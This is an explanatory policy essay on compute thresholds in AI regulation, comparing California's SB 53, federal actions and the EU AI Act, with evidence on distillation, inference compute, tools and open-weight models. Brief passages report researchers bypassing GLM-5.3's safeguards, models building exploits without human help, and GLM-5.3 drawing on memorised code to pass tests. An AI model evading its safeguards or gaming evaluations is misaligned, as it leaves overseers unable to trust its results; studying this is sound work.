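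The law journal article adds that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. Both works suggest a safety margin to account for this, and Heim and Koessler mention a factor of about ten. Dividing 10^26 by ten gives 10^25, the EU's threshold. The American laws have neither such a margin nor a lower threshold for models that anyone can download. The law journal article says a lower threshold may be justified for these models because other people can train them further and the developer can't take them back.

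### The case against

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the thresholds then in force were shortsighted and likely to fail. She writes that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She also found it striking that no model in use met the executive order's criteria, and took this as evidence that the government cared more about conjectured future dangers than about harm from systems already in use.

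Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks how compute thresholds serve as a first filter. They also expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. The two sides' disagreement over a threshold that covers no existing models is less about compute than about what the law should do. Such a threshold makes sense as an early warning of new abilities, but it does not help against present harms.

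Hooker objects to thresholds as governments have implemented them. She recommends dynamic thresholds, which change as the field does, and an index that combines several measures of risk in place of compute alone. Both would make the law somewhat less predictable. It might not be possible to calculate an index until test results were available, and if a rule covered, say, the top tenth of each year's models by compute, a developer could not be sure whether its model was covered until it knew how much compute its competitors had used.

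Since 2024, the strongest evidence for the critics has come from changes in how companies build models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that the old method suited regulators because progress required huge amounts of computing hardware and energy, so governments could see which companies were scaling up and roughly predict the results. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that this changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. o1 performs better when it uses more compute to answer a question, and training thresholds don't count that compute. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below SB 1047's limit, yet it beat many leading models at coding and mathematics.

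Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that legislators can define training compute well enough. Should the total include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run that failed? If a model keeps learning after release, does its total keep growing? If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, should the law also cover a successor that uses it but trains with too little compute to qualify on its own? SB 53's definition addresses none of these cases. States could answer the questions differently, so a model might count as a frontier model in one state but not another.

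Some critics would define covered models by what they can do. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation draw up a definition based on relevant abilities and update it regularly. Newsom raised a similar idea in his veto message, asking whether the law should evaluate a system's actual risks, whatever its size. Ball and Ramakrishnan dislike compute thresholds but also reject this approach, because developers who would be regulated for finding a dangerous ability have a reason not to look for one. They also concede that the law routinely uses proxies and that nobody has yet found a property of models that works better than compute.

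Both sides therefore agree that compute should not decide which safeguards a model ultimately needs, and SB 53 partly reflects this. The law uses compute to identify the developers it covers, then requires the large ones to set thresholds for dangerous abilities. But each company chooses its own thresholds and evaluates its own model.

The state laws do much less about dangerous models below 10^26. An early draft of SB 53 required the attorney general to alert the Legislature if smaller developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, though only a new law could have extended the act's duties to them. The final act only acknowledges that such models may appear and may call for more legislation. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the act's definitions. It must consider how early and how simply a developer can tell whether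 it is covered, and whether outsiders can check. Defenders of compute thresholds claim these same strengths for them, so the review may well favour keeping compute as the measure. The department can only advise, and no California official can use SB 53 to impose the act's duties on the developer of a dangerous model below the threshold.

### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models instead of deciding which models are dangerous enough to regulate. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. The law could count spending on compute alone, or combine several measures.

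Proponents of a spending-based threshold compare AI to banking, where products change quickly and a failure inside the company can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Leading AI companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models do, and legislators without technical training can follow them more easily. A threshold based on spending would therefore need fewer updates than one based on training compute.

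The more important advantage of rules about the developer is that they can cover risks that do not come from any one model. For example, a spy might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. A developer could also combine a highly capable general model with a weaker one that contains dangerous biological information, and create a risk that neither poses alone.

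They also avoid having to decide when a modified model counts as new. A company could report at fixed intervals on any major new abilities it has found in its systems, and separately before any decision that might greatly increase the danger.

A company might try to split its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that this trick would be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier.

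Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they do not have "any very good answer" to the objection that dangerous abilities will spread to developers who spend far less than the largest ones. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, a law that covers only billion-dollar developers would miss most of the developers making them. The problem is worse for models that anyone can download, because a person who removes the safeguards from a copy may have spent almost nothing. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and warn that strict controls on possessing models would endanger personal liberty. They maintain that the largest developers would need special rules even if dangerous abilities spread this widely.

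Their spending threshold would work better than a compute threshold for the efficient AI company in the table above, but no better for the small biology company. Spending and compute both measure the scale of an effort, so a threshold on either can miss a small project that is hazardous.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a compromise in which a developer that trains one model above 10^26 operations becomes subject to rules on its wider conduct. SB 53, signed two months after they published, comes close to this because its framework requirement covers internal governance and security as well as tests of particular models. But the law still depends on the compute count, so it has all the difficulties they describe in defining that count.

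### Federal action without a published threshold

The federal government took a different course in 2026 and set up only a voluntary framework. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which had reportedly found thousands of security flaws in major operating systems without human direction. The White House briefly considered some form of government review before release, according to CSIS. An executive order titled Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security followed in early June (Khan, 2026). Under the order, companies can choose to give the government early access to their models, and officials decide how to define which models are covered.

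On June 12 the government used a different power, export control. CSIS reports that a directive barred people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on July 1, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication. The analysis describes the outcome as a licensing system in practice. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, says that the administration regularly holds back releases based on "unspecified criteria".

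Officials with this much discretion can act against any model that worries them, regardless of its training compute, and Mythos drew their attention because of what it could do. But developers can't tell in advance whether they will be affected, and outsiders can't count false positives and false negatives because there is no stated rule to check decisions against.

Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. Khan explains that OpenAI's would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. The states' definitions could then become federal ones. Anthropic's earlier proposal, the Frontier Model Transparency Framework, was meant to apply only to the largest systems and developers.

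Congress had passed none of its own major AI proposals by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in Transformer that month, compares three of them: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would have the strictest pre-release rules, requiring approval for every advanced model. A false positive under SB 53 means some paperwork for the developer, but under an approval requirement it could delay a harmless product for months.

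## Dangerous abilities in models below the compute thresholds

In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. It described the model as the first that could build sophisticated exploits (code that attacks a program through one of its flaws) without human help. In August, the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai) released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Anthropic tested both models on flaws in Google's Chrome browser. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Mythos Preview built a complete exploit in 56 of 410 attempts and GLM-5.3 in 50.

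GLM-5.3 probably took much less training compute than the 10^26 operations in the American laws. Zhipu's technical report on an earlier version, *GLM-5* (2026), gives 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens:

6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists GLM-5.2 at the same size as GLM-5. Zhipu then built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and said in an announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), that "every gain comes from post-training", the phases after general training. The compute estimate leaves out post-training and assumes that GLM-5.2 learned from about as much text as GLM-5. Another 3.2 × 10^24 operations would take the total past the EU's threshold of 10^25, so GLM-5.3 could be on either side of it. The extra training would have to be nearly 14 times the estimate to take the total past 10^26.

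Critics of compute thresholds expect more such cases. They point to four things that can make a model more capable than one would expect from its counted operations: better algorithms, training on a stronger model's outputs, extra computation when people use the model, and the tools and software around it.

### Better algorithms

A better algorithm gets more ability out of each operation. Language models spend part of their computation comparing each token with the others in a text. GLM-5 compares each token only with those that seem relevant, which cuts this computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts. Kimi K3's developer says its design turns compute and data into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor's, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations with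 the old design would take 4 × 10^25 with the new one.

Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, measured a faster change across the field. Puri, a researcher at the think tank RAND, collected test scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. The training compute needed probably fell by less. A model with a tenth of the parameters uses just as much compute if it trains on ten times as much text, and the amount of text per active parameter in open-weight language models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Puri also warns that some developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

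Some kinds of training also add far more ability than others for the same amount of compute. A 2025 article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff gives the example of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason through trial and error. This training raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as its base model had. GLM-5.3 fits the same pattern. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, it took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 did so in none. SB 53 counts the operations used in this kind of training but gives them the same weight as any others.

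If better general training were the only change, legislators could lower the threshold from time to time. Epoch AI doubts that lowering it will be enough, because researchers have a poor understanding of how much ability each newer method adds and how the methods interact. Still, developers with the most compute can use the better algorithms too, so efficiency alone is no reason to expect small models to acquire a new ability first.

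### Training on a stronger model's outputs

In distillation, a smaller model can learn from the probabilities that a stronger parent model gave to many possible next tokens. After "the patient has a", for instance, the parent might give "fever" 30% and "cough" 20%. In ordinary training, a model learns only from the one token that came next. Each distillation example therefore carries more information, so the smaller model needs fewer examples.

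Training for Muse Glimmer 30B, a model small enough to run on a personal device, relied heavily on distillation. Its developers recorded the 256 highest-rated next tokens from a larger model, Muse Spark, while it was training. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports that for the first 95% of general training, the smaller model was trained only to match those predictions. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its parent model's performance with 3% of the parent's training compute.

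Epoch AI notes that current policies typically leave out both the computation used to train a parent model and the computation used to produce its outputs. Synthetic training text raises a similar problem. Phi-4 is a small model that learned partly from GPT-4o's writing, and generating the synthetic text it trained on took about a quarter of the compute budget for its general training. Executive Order 14110 did not count that computation, though the EU does.

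It is hard to say how much distillation helps the leading open-weight developers, most of them Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models, now three to six months behind the American leaders, could fall about nine months behind if companies block distillation and the US government restricts access to chips. That estimate does not separate the effects of the two measures, and several Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

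A distilled model learns from a larger parent model, so it can't exist before the parent begins training. If the parent crossed the threshold, a regulator may have had a chance to examine its abilities before the smaller model acquired them. But the legal duties of the parent's developer do not pass to the smaller model's developer. Lowering the threshold would only partly help, because the number of operations used to train the smaller model reflects little of what the parent contributed.

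### Extra computation when people use a model

A model can often solve a harder problem if it reasons for longer, as OpenAI's o1 showed. It can also make several attempts and keep the best. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured the effect of a larger token limit on hacking tasks, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With a limit of two million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex completed half of the tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. With ten million, it completed half of those that take 10.5 hours.

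Lyptus also found that the length of task the leading models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, going from 3.1 to 10.5 hours (nearly 1.8 doublings) takes about ten months, so using five times as much computation when running the model had about the same effect as ten months of progress. It is uncertain whether this holds for other kinds of task.

Cost is not much of an obstacle either. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models attack a simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a run at roughly $85 for two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, though GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as the best closed models.

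Samar Ansari's September 2026 review, *Beyond Training*, lists the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's voluntary code for frontier AI as regimes that attach no duty to this computation. SB 53's definition also leaves it out.

Extending the law to computation at the time of use would be difficult. Cloud companies could keep records of it, as some scholars want them to do for training, but they would have to track huge numbers of small requests, many sent by other programs, whereas a large training run is one long job for a known customer. Monitoring those requests would also intrude much more on people's privacy. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict use, and found that companies already sell or run the basic technology for fifteen. None would be adequate against a government determined to evade it, and all are less effective when people run a model on their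 own machines.

### Tools and software around the model

A model can do more if the software around it lets it run code, search the web and store notes, because it no longer has to do arithmetic and recall facts unaided. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, turns a general model into a far more capable programming assistant by giving it access to outside tools and databases. OpenAI's o3 also performed much better with tools than without them in Epoch AI's comparison.

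No single number describes the effect of tools, because a tool such as a code editor may help a lot with one task and not at all with another. The law journal article's factor of 5 to 30 is the closest to a general estimate, but it covers other techniques as well as tools.

Open-weight models also benefit from software that lets them use tools. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, the evaluator vals.ai gives every model the same tools. GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 on this test, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Other companies and users can keep improving such software long after a model's release, so the model's abilities may grow while its weights and legal classification stay the same.

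### Puri's study of low-compute models

Puri also estimated how much computing power a criminal or propagandist would need to do harm with small models. He counted models with fewer than 30 billion parameters as low-compute. By the usual formula, a model with 30 billion parameters would reach 10^25 operations only after training on about 56 trillion tokens, nearly twice as many as GLM-5 used.

The study modelled disinformation on social media, phishing emails tailored to their victims, fraud with cloned voices, and deepfakes, including those used for sexual extortion. To set a realistic scale, Puri started from documented cases, such as an automated campaign of some 50,000 to 100,000 posts around the Brexit referendum. He then

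1. broke each campaign down into pieces of text, images and audio;
2. generated pieces of each kind on an NVIDIA V100, an older data-center chip, while software recorded the operations and memory traffic;
3. added up the requirements and varied uncertain details, such as image resolution and model size, to get a range.

For every campaign, much of the estimated range was within the capacity of a single V100 GPU or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would exceed the upper estimates for all of the campaigns.

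These results show that small models are cheap to run at the necessary scale, but not that the campaigns would succeed. Puri accepts that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough, but cites other experiments that suggest they may be. In one, a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group. In two others, people spotted fake faces or fake voices only about 60% of the time.

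Puri then asked whether regulators could solve the problem by lowering their compute limits. He measured five ordinary workloads: recognising objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls, detecting spam and training a recommendation system. Each took more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. The compute for a single biomedical experiment could produce hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop a great deal of legitimate work.

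The argument works better against limits on access to computing power, such as export controls on chips, than against a training threshold. Running a model for a disinformation campaign is not training, so a training threshold does not count the compute it uses. SB 53 also applies only to general-purpose models, so lowering its threshold would not cover spam filters, but it would cover many small language models whose developers have done nothing dangerous.

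Whether Puri's campaigns count as false negatives also depends on the law's purpose. SB 53 targets single catastrophic incidents, and most frauds are much smaller, but their combined losses are large. The FBI reported $2.9 billion in losses from business email scams in 2023, though not all of those scams involved AI.

### Do new abilities appear first in the largest models?

Defenders of thresholds can point to the order in which hacking abilities have appeared. AISI has tested for these abilities since 2023, and the most capable models have always been closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. Two of these, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI has seen, both in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular found the open-weight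 model could carry out multistage attacks. Irregular had already seen the same progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

Closed models are not necessarily the largest, though. In May 2026, Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations, and neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 was among them. Both may have exceeded that level, but without published figures, outsiders cannot confirm that a compute filter would have selected them.

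Size has helped open-weight models at hacking, but the largest model is not always the best. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was better than GLM-5.2 at building exploits, using the same test as Anthropic. GLM-5.3, with about a quarter as many parameters as Kimi K3, then became the best open-weight model at hacking.

Researchers have estimated how long an ability takes to spread from closed to open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of the best open-weight model and looked back to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. For hacking alone, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index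 from Epoch AI. The other estimates below come from Epoch AI's general index, from tests by AISI, CAISI and Lyptus, and from a report by Mozilla.

| Estimate | Date | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months (6 for the best American model) |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
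| CAISI (2026) | May 2026 | General, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of test explains some of the spread. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Prior exposure to test material may inflate open-weight models' scores. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in public code, the model had drawn on memorised code in about 80% of the successful runs that reviewers examined. Irregular has seen closed models do this too. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

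All of these estimates also start from a closed model's public release. Its developer may have had a model with the same ability for weeks or months before that. A regulator who learned of a model before training, as a compute threshold allows, could have more warning than the table suggests.

### What a regulator can do with a few months

The limited release of Mythos Preview gives some idea of how useful a head start can be. During that release, defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). A regulator could use such a period to study a new ability, prepare tests for later models, warn hospitals or power companies, and ask software makers to fix the most serious flaws first.

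Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix, and attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Even with a lag, a regulator cannot take back an open-weight model or monitor what people do with their copies. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.3, but AISI had also found it easy to bypass the safeguards of the open-weight models it tested.

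A few months is also too short for most legislation. An ability could spread to open-weight models between California's yearly reviews of SB 53's definitions. The EU can respond faster by designating an individual model.

Abilities continue to spread after a model is released. Kimi K3 needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware caught up with the leading models of the day within a year. A regulator may therefore have more time to prepare for amateurs than for organised groups that can rent servers.

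AISI estimated the lag for hacking at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, then lowered its estimate to 4 to 7 months. Restrictions on chips and distillation could lengthen the lag again. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had concluded that governments could no longer confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

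This lag exists with or without a compute threshold, but a threshold helps a regulator use the time if the first dangerous model crosses it and someone examines the model promptly. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic itself decided to give defenders a head start.

### Which misses are delays and which are systematic

A threshold meant to warn of new abilities still does so if a covered model shows the ability before a model below the threshold does. Better algorithms and distillation mostly give models below the threshold abilities that covered models have already shown, as long as the leading developers stay ahead. GLM-5.3 would be an example if Mythos Preview exceeded the threshold.

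If the purpose of a threshold is to impose duties on the developer of every dangerous model, it systematically misses these same cases. An open-weight model that catches up using less compute stays below the threshold, however dangerous it is. Lowering the threshold can correct for better algorithms for a while, but it corrects poorly for distillation, because the compute missing from the distilled model's total was used to train a different model.

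Any rule that counts only training compute systematically underestimates what models can do, because they also gain abilities from computation at the time of use and from new tools. The largest models gain from these too, so a regulator who examines those models may still get an early warning. But a smaller model can become dangerous after release without a new training run to alert the regulator. A rule would need a later trigger, such as retesting a model when users find a much better way to run it.

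Compute thresholds also systematically miss the fraud and disinformation campaigns that Puri describes. Police already know about this danger, so waiting for a larger model to reveal it would not help. Waiting may not help with small specialised biology models either, because their abilities need not appear in a large general model first.

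## The EU AI Act: a compute presumption backed by a list of criteria

A model like GLM-5.3, which nearly matched a leading closed model at attacking Chrome, probably falls outside the American state laws because its training took far fewer than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act gives officials more discretion. Exceeding its compute threshold creates a presumption that the model's developer can contest, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold after weighing a list of criteria.

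The Act calls that company the provider. Every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers must also document the model, unless they release it under a free and open-source licence and it has no systemic risk. A provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must also test the model, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

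### How a model enters the class

*Article 51*, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out two ways a model can qualify for the class. Under point (a) of the first paragraph, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which another article defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under point (b), a model qualifies if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

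Compute appears only in the second paragraph, which presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. Point (a) therefore depends on capability, for which the operation count is a proxy. A model that equalled the world's best after 6 × 10^24 operations would also meet point (a), but its provider would have to recognise this without a numerical threshold. Researchers advising the Commission have proposed a score based on standard tests that could provide one.

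The European Commission's *Article 52*, in the version of July 2026, lays down the procedure.

1. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition in point (a), or of learning that the model will meet it.
2. With the notification, the provider may argue that this model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk.
3. If the arguments are too weak, the Commission rejects them and the model counts as one with systemic risk.
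4. The Commission may also designate a model on its own initiative, or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, using the criteria in Annex XIII. It can likewise designate a model that a provider should have notified but did not.
5. The provider of a model designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new and detailed reasons, and again six months after a refusal.

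Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, points out that notification may be due before training ends. It could even be due before training starts. Erben and colleagues estimated that developers know one to three weeks before the main run that a model will cross a threshold, which would put the two-week deadline between one week before the run starts and one week after.

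The provider bears the burden of proof. It could try to show that the model is weaker than its operation count suggests, perhaps because the training went badly. Or it could accept that the model is among the most capable and argue that it is safe anyway. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, give the example of a model with near-perfect safeguards. A provider would find that hard to show for an open-weight model, since anyone with a copy can try to remove the safeguards.

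### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

When the Commission considers designating a model, it must take account of

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- its results on tests of ability, together with its autonomy, its adaptability to new tasks and the tools it can use;
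- whether it has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the law presumes once the model "has been made available to at least 10 000 registered business users" in the EU;
- the number of registered end users.

The law gives no weights, formula or passing score. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, calls only for an "overall assessment" of the criteria. In its published answers about the Act, the European Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, which suggests that one very high factor might be enough, but nothing commits officials to that approach. System C, one of the five invented systems in the hurricane section, had 9 out of 10 for reach and low ratings for everything else. The law would allow officials to designate it based on its highest rating or to decline based on its average.

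Three of the seven criteria, parameters, data and compute, also overlap. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model trained with unusually little compute can't have both a large number of parameters and a large dataset. An official who counted how many criteria a model met would be counting size up to three times. The case for designating a small but dangerous model has to rest on the remaining criteria, above all test results.

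The two criteria on users can miss much of the use of open-weight models, which are the hardest to control, because people who download a model and run it on their own machines don't register with anyone. The count of business users can also overstate use, since, read literally, it depends on how many businesses could use the model. A cloud company with 10,000 European business customers might trigger the presumption by adding a model to its catalogue, even if few of those customers ever try it.

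### Can wide use alone be enough?

Suppose 50 million Europeans use a chatbot built on a two-year-old model. The model is far from the most advanced, but it gives slanted answers about elections. It is unclear whether the Commission could designate the model.

Several passages suggest that a model could be designated for its reach even without frontier capabilities. Recital 111 would put a model in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Article 51 refers to equivalent "capabilities or an impact", and the words "or an impact" would add little if every designated model also needed frontier capabilities. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, concludes that taking reach into account is legally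 feasible, but presents it as one criterion among others.

The main obstacle is Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The definition mentions reach only as one way such a risk can have a significant impact on the EU market. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. Hacker and colleagues conclude that high-impact capabilities are necessary for systemic risk but not sufficient.

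Much then depends on the word "specific". On a narrow reading, a whole category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, would have to be unique to the most advanced models. Hardly any risk would qualify, because older models pose risks in the same categories. On a broad reading, the most advanced models would only need to share the ability behind the risk, such as writing text, so slanted answers from an old chatbot could qualify. Hacker and colleagues would prefer the broad reading, but they think the law better supports one in between, under which a risk is systemic only if the most advanced models make it significantly greater. The Commission's guidelines also support this middle reading, since they treat high-impact capabilities as distinguishing the most advanced models from others.

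That reading keeps the old chatbot outside the class. If newer models are no more slanted, its slant is not a systemic risk in the Act's sense, however many people use the chatbot. Hacker and colleagues regard this as a mistake in the law. They point to image models well behind the frontier that people have used to make fake nude pictures of real women and children. They also note that a model can drop out of the class when rivals release better ones, even though its flaws and users have not changed.

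The EU's Digital Services Act avoids both problems for online platforms because its threshold of 45 million monthly users does not depend on how advanced a platform is. Hacker and colleagues propose that the AI Act define systemic risk broadly and state separately which models carry the extra duties. Legislators could still exempt small companies or set a compute threshold, but they would be openly choosing whom to burden, without implying that other models are safe.

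Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but can't override its articles, so the stricter reading seems better supported. On that reading, Annex XIII is a firmer basis for adding a low-compute model with frontier hacking ability to the class than for adding a popular but mediocre one. It may not be a basis for adding a specialist biology model, because the class contains only general-purpose models, which must be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

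### A proposal for counting users

Röttger and colleagues are concerned with harms that appear only when many people use the same model. Their main example is bias. A chatbot might tend to argue against AI regulation when asked about it, use gender stereotypes in stories, treat American customs as universal or give misleading answers about climate change. Each answer has little effect, but the effects add up. If a bias changed the mind of one user in 1,000, a model with 20 million users would change 20,000 minds in the same direction.

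The model can do this without being especially capable and without anyone misusing it. Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes, so these harms are probably less severe than those people fear from frontier models. But they consider it almost certain that these harms are already happening, whereas experts disagree about how likely the catastrophes are.

They define reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly. Someone who types a question into a chatbot counts, and someone who reads an article that a chatbot wrote does not. Including the readers would bring in practically every internet user and make the number useless. For each model it offers, a company would report every month

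- the number of registered users who sent more than a set number of requests;
- the number of separate internet addresses that did so, for services without registration;
- the number of customers who did so through an API, a connection that lets other software use the model.

The Commission would then add up the reports for each model. The number of API customers alone would be far too low, because one customer may run an app with a million users, so the proposal also requires the app's operator to report. Suppose a model has 3 million users in its developer's own app and 2,000 API customers, one of which runs a homework app with 1.5 million pupils. The total is 4,502,000. This includes both the homework company and its pupils, and counts twice anyone who uses both apps, but Röttger and colleagues expect such double counting to make little difference.

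The proposal relies on companies' own figures, as the compute threshold does, rather than on easier sources of data. Downloads, news coverage and online popularity don't show how many Europeans used a model in a given month. Usage would be hard to measure with surveys because the Act applies to models, and most people who use ChatGPT don't know which version is answering them.

Regulators would have to set two main thresholds. For deciding which companies must report, the study suggests a figure in the thousands of users, which by its estimate would cover hundreds of companies. It suggests a figure in the millions for deciding when a model's reach counts towards systemic risk. Nobody has the data to set either threshold precisely, so companies would report for several months before any duties depended on the numbers. Regulators would also have to choose how many requests a person must make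 to count as a user. The study recommends more than one, to exclude people who try a model only once.

Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the EU should adopt their proposal. A test based on reach alone would extend the heavier duties to popular models with modest abilities, add costs for more companies and perhaps draw attention away from the most dangerous models. The Commission would need experts on social bias as well as experts on weapons and hacking, and some governments would object that rules on bias are political. Röttger and colleagues also do not settle whether the Act allows the Commission to demand monthly reports. Their study leaves out models that hospitals or power grids depend on, which could pose a large risk despite having few users.

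The extra duties also might not reduce these harms. One duty is to protect the model against theft, which does not make its answers less biased. Providers can test for bias as part of their general risk assessment, but the code of practice that the Commission uses to spell out the duties does not include discrimination among the four risks it names for special attention. Those are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A model that entered the class because of its reach could therefore face duties designed mainly for other risks.

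### How many models the presumption will cover

The threshold of 10^25 operations is fixed, while the definition behind it refers to the most advanced models of the day. As those models grow, the presumption will cover more and more models that no longer match them. These false positives are systematic, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives an idea of their number. The forecasters, writing in April 2025,

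1. projected the total compute used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year;
2. assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028;
3. assumed that the largest model each year would take between 5% and 50% of that training compute;
4. spread the training compute across model sizes as developers had done from 2017 to 2023, with about 90% going to models within a factor of ten of the largest;
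5. drew models at random in each size range until the compute ran out, repeated this 1,000 times and counted the results.

The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the range that contains 90% of the simulations.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
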